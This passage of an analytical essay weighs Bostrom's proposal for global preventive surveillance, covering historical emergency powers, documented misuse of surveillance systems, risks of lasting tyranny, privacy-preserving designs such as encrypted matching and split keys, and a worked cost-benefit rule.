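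The record after much smaller attacks supports his prediction. Ten weeks after Japan bombed Pearl Harbor in 1941, President Roosevelt signed the order under which the government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens. After September 11, 2001, the United States detained 762 foreigners on immigration charges while the FBI checked whether they had links to terrorism, which took 80 days on average. Britain passed a law that year to hold foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial, and used it until its highest court ruled against it in 2004. Parliament then replaced detention with curfews and limits on whom suspects could meet. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and kept it for almost two years, during which police carried out more than 4,000 searches without a judge's prior approval. A 2017 law kept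 milder versions of several emergency powers until the end of 2020, and the French parliament then extended them and made them permanent in 2021.

How much liberty people keep under enforcement after harm depends on how often attacks come and whether the resulting emergency powers expire. If an attack every 20 years brought five years of emergency rule, people would live under it for a quarter of the time, whereas preventive surveillance would be constant. If attacks came every five years, emergency rule would never end. A single attack that killed a billion people might also make it permanent.

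Governments can also respond more narrowly. After Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway, Japanese officials asked to dissolve the sect under a law against subversive groups, but an independent commission refused in 1997. In 1999, parliament passed a law that let a security agency inspect organizations that had committed indiscriminate mass murder. The agency has watched Aum's successor groups ever since. This surveillance affects a few thousand people in a country of more than 120 million.

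A country with universal surveillance would face the same pressure if an attacker evaded it. Its citizens would already have given up their privacy, so a frightened government that wanted stronger measures would have few options except to take away the freedom of people it merely suspected.

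## Misuse of the system and designs meant to prevent it

A system that can find someone preparing a plague can also be used to find someone organizing a strike. Officials could use the same cameras and change only what the software looks for. Misuse could start with a slight expansion of the system's purpose and end with a faction using it to stay in power permanently. Several designs would make this harder, but most work only if someone outside the faction controls some of the computers or police.

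### From metro fares to protests

Moscow's metro introduced Sfera as a convenience that lets passengers pay by looking into a camera. By 2022 the police had reportedly used it to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. They also arrested former protesters shortly before major holidays, when nobody had yet planned a new protest. A 2022 Russian law restricts how organizations handle biometric data but exempts the police and intelligence services.

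*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares Sfera with five other AI systems: an American network of number-plate cameras, British face-recognition vans, a welfare-fraud detector in Amsterdam, Israel's Lavender software for selecting military targets, and a police platform in Xinjiang. At least three of the six followed a security crisis. The Xinjiang platform draws on medical records, utility bills and a database of second-hand cars. Officials had collected most of this data for other reasons.

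Some of these systems had safeguards that people ignored. American police have to record why they search the number-plate network, but they often give reasons too vague for an auditor to check. The Israeli military said its analysts verified Lavender's targets. According to investigative reports, analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that he was male. Amsterdam officials, by contrast, scrapped the welfare system after audits found bias. It is the only one of the six systems that a government has formally dismantled.

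Sania and colleagues looked for features that help authoritarian practices and left the study of features that restrain them to later work. They chose their six cases partly because public documentation was available, so the cases can't show how often surveillance systems go wrong. But they are good evidence that surveillance systems come to be used for more purposes under elected governments as well as dictators, and that a rule requiring human review does little if nobody checks the reviewers.

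### What has ended past tyrannies

Voters or judges can narrow a system's purpose again after it has widened. Bostrom worries more about lock-in, in which a regime becomes practically impossible to change. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, the government might never allow the experiments through which people could discover a better way to live. An intolerant majority could do similar damage, because dissenters could not stay anonymous.

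The economist Bryan Caplan examined how likely this is in a chapter on totalitarianism, parts of which he published on the economics website Econlib (2005). The worst regimes of the twentieth century were fairly short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years, Soviet killing fell greatly after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan asks whether being short-lived is inherent in totalitarianism or was just luck. If it was luck, a future regime could study these failures and avoid them.

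| What weakened a tyranny | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat by other states | Nazi Germany in 1945 | A world government, which would have no foreign enemies |
| A successor with different aims | China after Mao | AI officials whose values never change |
| Comparison with freer countries | The Soviet Union in the 1980s | A world government, which would leave nothing to compare |
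| Police who would not shoot | Leipzig in October 1989 | Automated police |
| A secret plot by officers | Portugal in 1974 | Surveillance of everyone, including officers |

Caplan thinks a totalitarian regime's long-term survival depends mainly on succession, which rival states make difficult. The regime has to learn from its rivals to keep up with them, and this exposes its future leaders to ideas that weaken their faith in the system. North Korea, founded in 1948, has passed power from father to son twice and shut out most foreign influence, but it has fallen far behind South Korea. A world government could shut out new ideas without falling behind anyone. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the main political danger. The main technological danger, in his view, is anything that solves the problem of succession.

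Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more, as he recounted on Econlib (2008). He called this a guess and said he had never lost a night's sleep over it. He also suggested that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for such a government, since few problems have turned out to be as intolerable as people thought at the time. This warning is useful for campaigns against poverty, his main example, because a country that does too little can try again later, but it is much weaker for a pathogen that kills most people.

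### Loyal machines

AI could remove the other restraints in the table. Every dictator so far has needed soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse orders or change sides. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German security forces let them pass. The Stasi had watched the population as closely as any secret police in history, but the government still needed people willing to shoot the marchers.

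MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that drones and robots with total loyalty to one leader would end this dependence. A regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its officials with fresh copies, so that their values never drift. A world constitution enforced this way might last an extremely long time. They add that surveillance could also catch people plotting a coup, which would be welcome in a democracy but disastrous under a tyrant.

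The argument is a forecast that assumes engineers can make an AI reliably loyal to somebody. If they can't, a dictator who hands the police over to AI takes a considerable risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that hackers, company insiders or hidden instructions could turn an automated army against its owner. This might deter a cautious dictator, but it is little reassurance to everyone else, because someone unelected would still control the army.

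Evidence from China supports a more modest version of the claim. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local unrest with government contracts for face recognition, and found that local police bought more of the technology after unrest. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so comparing places with and without it would not show whether it works. The study instead used weather conditions that make people more likely to gather in the streets. Under the same conditions, there was less unrest in places where the police had already bought more face recognition than in places where they had bought less. AI that other government departments had bought had no such effect.

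Police forces that bought more of the technology later hired fewer staff and moved towards skilled desk jobs. That is a small step towards a state that needs fewer people willing to confront a crowd. The purchases also helped the industry. Within two years of its first contract of this kind, a company was producing about 49 per cent more software products, including commercial ones. But Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their results show that cameras can reduce protest under an existing one-party government, but fall far short of showing that cameras could make such a government permanent.

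### Could surveillance create its own enemies?

Ćirković's "Ye Wenjie effect" is the idea that totalitarianism produces people who want to destroy civilization. If he is right, more surveillance could make society more oppressive and radicalize more people, and governments would respond with still more surveillance. Ćirković cites Liu Cixin's novel and general writing on totalitarianism, but no data. Even the novel is mixed evidence, because its heroine Ye Wenjie's main collaborator is an American billionaire whom radical environmentalism has turned against humanity.

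Real cases are mixed too. Egyptian jailers tortured Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, in the early 1980s. Some people who knew him thought this had hardened him, but he already belonged to a violent group. Aum Shinrikyo developed in a free and prosperous democracy. In his 2007 book *What Makes a Terrorist*, the economist Alan Krueger found that international terrorists tend to come from countries with few civil liberties. That fits Ćirković's claim, but it is a correlation, and most of those terrorists had political aims and no wish to end civilization.

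A simple calculation shows how strong the effect would have to be. If surveillance stops a given share of attacks, the number of would-be attackers can grow by this factor before as many attacks succeed as without it:

break-even growth = 1 ÷ (1 − share of attacks stopped)

If a system stops half of all attacks but doubles the number of people attempting them, as many attacks succeed as before. A system that stops 99 per cent would have to multiply the number of attackers by a hundred to cancel its benefit. The vicious circle in which surveillance creates more attackers is therefore most worrying when the surveillance is oppressive but not very effective. A few radicalized insiders could still matter a great deal, since they would know what the cameras miss.

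Some of Bostrom's critics argue that a world surveillance state would itself raise the risk of catastrophe. To stay in power it would want better weapons than its subjects could build, so it would have reason to look for the very inventions it was supposed to suppress. It might block vaccines or other protective research if new industries threatened its supporters. It might also kill its opponents, and if they made up 15 per cent of humanity, their deaths alone would meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

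History supports part of the critics' argument. The famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward killed perhaps 15 to 45 million people, or 0.5 to 1.5 per cent of the world's population at the time. The Khmer Rouge killed around a fifth of Cambodia's people in less than four years. A world government could do such harm on a global scale, because everyone would live within its borders. The critics also point out that a government with the power to solve a problem may not use it well. For example, most rich countries pay farm subsidies that economists have criticized for generations.

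The claim about weapons is more speculative. The Soviet biological weapons programme seems to fit it, but the Soviet Union had foreign rivals to fear, and a world state would have none. Mass killing now exposes rulers to revolt and economic collapse, and Bostrom considers the possibility that AI police and robot workers would remove those risks. He replies that the same technology would let rulers keep power without killing anyone, and would make it cheap to give everyone a good standard of living. His reply is somewhat reassuring about rulers who want only power, but not about rulers who hate a particular group, as the Nazis did.

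### Too late or too early

The panopticon would take years to build, so a government that waited for an obvious danger might be too late. But a system built early and left switched off would be what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because it would only need to be switched on. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in homes that officials activated only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would still be there when a panicked or malicious government took office.

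An example with invented numbers compares waiting to build the system with building it early. Suppose that the system takes ten years to build, and that once the dangerous technology exists, civilization has a 5 per cent chance of devastation each year until the system is ready. If the government starts building only when the technology arrives, the chance of devastation before the system is ready is about 40 per cent. Suppose the government instead builds the system 40 years before the technology arrives, and a faction has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of seizing it while it sits idle. The chance that a faction seizes it during those 40 years is about 3.9 per cent.

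Building early looks much better if the technology is certain to arrive. But the faction might seize the system even if the technology never arrives. If tyranny and devastation are equally bad, and the finished system works perfectly, building early is better only when the technology has more than about a 10 per cent chance of arriving.

Governments could also shorten the wait without installing anything, by designing the sensors, drafting the law and training the judges who would supervise the system. If this cut the building time from ten years to four, the chance of devastation during the wait would fall from 40 to 19 per cent. Building early would then be better only if the technology had more than a 21 per cent chance of arriving.

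Bostrom responds to the fear of tyranny by arguing that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis. Suppose the careful project carries a 2 per cent chance of lasting tyranny and a panicked one 10 per cent. The careful project reduces the overall risk if a panicked one would otherwise be more than 20 per cent likely. This is a serious argument because crises do produce hasty surveillance.

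However, the reply assumes that a careful system would survive the crisis unchanged. In 1978, after investigations of earlier abuses, the US Congress set up a special court to approve the wiretapping of suspected foreign agents. Weeks after the attacks of September 2001, President Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some international communications without that court's approval, and the public found out only in 2005. A panicked government that inherited a working panopticon could go much further and faster than one that had to build one first.

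### Letting the system reveal less

Bostrom's answer to turnkey totalitarianism is structured transparency, which means designing the system so that each party learns only what its task requires and no party can run it alone. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) divides the job into five parts. A tag that films its wearer unpacking laboratory glassware can illustrate them:

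1. **Input privacy:** software examines the film without letting anybody watch it.
2. **Output privacy:** the answer doesn't allow anyone to work out other facts about the wearer.
3. **Input verification:** a digital signature shows that the film came from that tag and that nobody has forged it.
4. **Output verification:** officials can check that the approved software produced the answer.
5. **Flow governance:** rules settle who may change any of this.

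The simplest way to achieve the first is to analyse the film inside the tag and send out only an alarm. Another is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data that it can't read. A third, secure multi-party computation, divides the work among several computers so that none of them sees all the data. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) reports that homomorphic encryption takes heavy computation even for simple tasks, while multi-party computation takes less but requires the computers to exchange many more messages. If encryption made the analysis a thousand times as expensive, $100 of computing per person would become $100,000, so continuous video would probably have to be analysed inside the tag.

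Output privacy is easy to overlook. An officer who is allowed to see only totals might ask how many residents of a street attended a rally and get the answer 14. If the officer then asks again, leaving out the family at number 12, and gets 13, someone in that family attended. The software therefore has to limit combinations of questions as well as single ones.

Encrypted search can reveal only matches. Suppose the police have a secret list of dangerous DNA sequences, and a company has a confidential order. Each side turns its sequences into numbers and scrambles them with its own secret key, and then the other side scrambles the results again. If the order of scrambling makes no difference, matching sequences end up as the same number.

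In a toy version, the company raises each number to the power of 3, the police raise it to the power of 5, and both keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. A sequence with the number 5 becomes 10 and then 19 if the company goes first, or 20 and then 19 if the police do. A sequence with the number 7 ends up as 14, so the two sides can see that it doesn't match. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can unscramble them by trying every key. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, offers encrypted screening of DNA orders, so a laboratory can have an order checked without showing the design to the screener.

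Matching files against a list provides no check on whether the list itself is proper. In 2021 Apple proposed to compare photographs being uploaded to its cloud storage with a database of known images of child abuse, and to review an account only after about 30 matches. Critics objected that governments could demand that other pictures, such as political cartoons, be added to the database, and Apple abandoned the plan the following year. Matching also detects only what is already known, so the panopticon would have to spot a new kind of weapon through judgments about behaviour, which are prone to false alarms.

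### Splitting permission, checking and expiry

One way to stop officials from opening recordings alone is to split the key among several people. If the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person knows a different point elsewhere on the line, any two can draw the line and find the key. One person alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Using a curve instead of a line can raise the number of people required to three or more. Better versions let the holders open one file at a time without ever putting the whole key together.

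Suppose five bodies hold shares, perhaps a court, a parliament, the police, a civil liberties group and a foreign government, and each has a 10 per cent chance of becoming corrupt. If any three can open a file, there is a 0.9 per cent chance that enough are corrupt to open one improperly. Requiring all five reduces this to one in 100,000. But if each body has a 90 per cent chance of being reachable in an emergency, the chance of reaching all five is 59 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for at least three.

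These figures depend on the bodies being independent. If one party appoints the heads of all five, they may all become corrupt together, which would bring the chance back to 10 per cent. Bostrom's bomb of glass and metal might also leave only minutes for a decision. The holders would then have to delegate approval to staff or software, which would become the obvious target for anyone trying to capture the system.

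Auditors look for misuse that the keys didn't prevent. Several organizations keep copies of a log of every search, so that nobody can quietly delete an entry. If auditors check a random 1 per cent of searches, an officer who looks up a former girlfriend once will almost certainly get away with it, but if someone makes 100 improper searches, there is a 63 per cent chance that auditors will examine at least one. The number-plate network shows that auditors also need a specific reason for each search that they can check, such as a case number. Somebody must also be willing to punish officers who misuse the system.

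Expiry dates limit the recordings and powers that a future government can inherit. The software can delete recordings after a month, and a law can end the programme unless legislators renew it. Under the Patriot Act of 2001, 16 surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept renewing Section 215, the legal basis for the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. Another deadline in 2015 helped to force the vote that ended this collection, and the section's expanded powers lapsed in 2020. Expiry dates are slow and unreliable, but they give opponents another chance to win. They would help much less if officials had kept secret copies of the recordings or if legislators had become too afraid to vote against renewal.

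### Citizens watching the watchers

David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, thinks that hiding information from the powerful is hopeless, because data is easy to copy and always leaks. In an essay for the IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, he recommends that citizens watch the powerful in return by filming the police, exposing officials and joining organizations that can afford lawyers. He also wants power divided among rivals, so that governments, companies and agencies watch one another.

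His best example is Rialto, California, where the police began wearing cameras in 2012. Over the next year complaints against officers fell by 88 per cent, from 24 to three, and their use of force fell by 60 per cent. These counts were small, and a later trial with more than 2,000 officers in Washington, DC, found no clear effect on either. Filming the police may still help in particular cases, such as when a court must decide whether the officer or the suspect is lying.

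Brin wrote the essay in reply to another novelist, Peter Watts, who compared looking back at the authorities to a staring contest with a large and aggressive animal. Watts pointed out that parts of the recording equipment in Los Angeles police cars kept disappearing. Brin answered that cameras are becoming too cheap and numerous to destroy, and that an officer had gone to prison for breaking the phone of someone he was arresting. That answer relies on courts to convict such officers and the press to show the film. Looking back at the authorities also works better in the street than in a data centre, where a bystander can't see who has changed the software.

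Every one of these safeguards needs someone honest in a position to refuse.

| Safeguard | What it assumes about the hardware | What it assumes about the police |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis inside the tag | The maker hasn't added a hidden way to send everything | They don't force the maker to add one |
| Encrypted search | Each side keeps its own key, and an independent body approves the list | They act only on genuine matches |
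| Split permission | Rival bodies hold the shares on separate machines | They can't coerce enough of the holders |
| Audit | Outsiders hold copies of the log | They accept punishment of their own members |
| Expiry dates | No secret copies exist | They obey when the law ends |
| Citizens watching | People own cameras and networks that officials can't switch off | They obey courts and let witnesses go |

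If one faction controls the chip factories, the data centres and the police, all six fail together. Having rival countries inspect chips before use would make the hardware harder to subvert, and locally controlled police would be harder to capture all at once than one world force. Both measures would slow the system down. Bostrom expects that clever design could make surveillance effective and "somewhat resistant" to misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this. He adds that a good system might have faults that appear only after years of normal operation, or might inspire other governments to build copies without the safeguards.

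### A rule for deciding

Someone weighing all this could start from a simple inequality. Build the system only if:

v × r × D > t × T + C

Here *v* is the chance, over some period, of a danger that only surveillance could contain, *r* is the share of that danger the system would remove, and *D* is the loss if it struck. On the other side, *t* is the added chance of lasting tyranny, *T* is the loss from that tyranny, and *C* is the running cost in liberty and money. If *v* is 5 per cent, *r* is 50 per cent, *D* equals *T*, and *C* is zero, the two sides are equal when *t* is 2.5 per cent. These numbers are only illustrations, and changing them changes the answer a great deal:

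| v | r | T compared with D | C as a share of D | Break-even t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | Equal | 0 | 2.5% |
| 1% | 50% | Equal | 0 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 50% | Equal | 0 | 10% |
| 5% | 10% | Equal | 0 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 50% | Ten times as large | 0 | 0.25% |
| 5% | 50% | One-tenth as large | 0 | 25% |
| 5% | 50% | Equal | 1% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 50% | Equal | 3% | None, because C alone exceeds the benefit |

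The chance *v* should be smaller than the chance that Bostrom's hypothesis is true, because *v* leaves out dangers that vaccines, DNA screening or a treaty could contain. The share *r* should allow for plots the software misses and for any attackers the system creates. If the critics are right that a surveillance state would produce new weapons, *r* could be negative, and then no value of *t* would justify building the system.

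*T* depends on how long the tyranny lasts. Civilization might recover from the death of 15 per cent of humanity within a few decades, while the tyranny Caplan describes would last a thousand years or more, so *T* could easily exceed *D*. If the danger is human extinction, *D* is probably larger, since even people under a terrible government might one day be free.

Money matters more than the usual arguments suggest. Running the panopticon for 50 years at 1 per cent of world output a year would cost half a year's output. Suppose the catastrophe would kill 15 per cent of humanity and each life is worth 100 years of average output per person. *D* is then 15 years of world output. If *v* is 5 per cent over the 50 years and *r* is 50 per cent, the expected benefit is less than 0.4 years' output, so the system isn't worth its cost even if it carries no risk of tyranny. If the catastrophe would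 kill everyone, *D* is 100 years of output and the expected benefit is 2.5 years, five times the cost. If the system also pursued ordinary crime, the savings from that would offset part of its cost.

The hardest number to estimate is *t*. Caplan's 5 per cent over a thousand years, if spread evenly, would be about 0.26 per cent over 50 years. To reach the break-even figure of 2.5 per cent, a project would have to add almost ten times that background risk. A global panopticon might still do so, because it would put in place much of a world government, which Caplan thinks is the main political route to lasting tyranny.

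The rule also applies to extending a smaller system. Suppose watching only people who work with dangerous pathogens would remove 20 per cent of the danger, and watching everybody would remove 50 per cent. With *v* at 5 per cent, *T* equal to *D* and no running cost, the smaller system is worth building if it adds less than 1 percentage point to the chance of lasting tyranny. Extending it to the other eight billion people is worthwhile only if doing so adds less than a further 1.5 percentage points.
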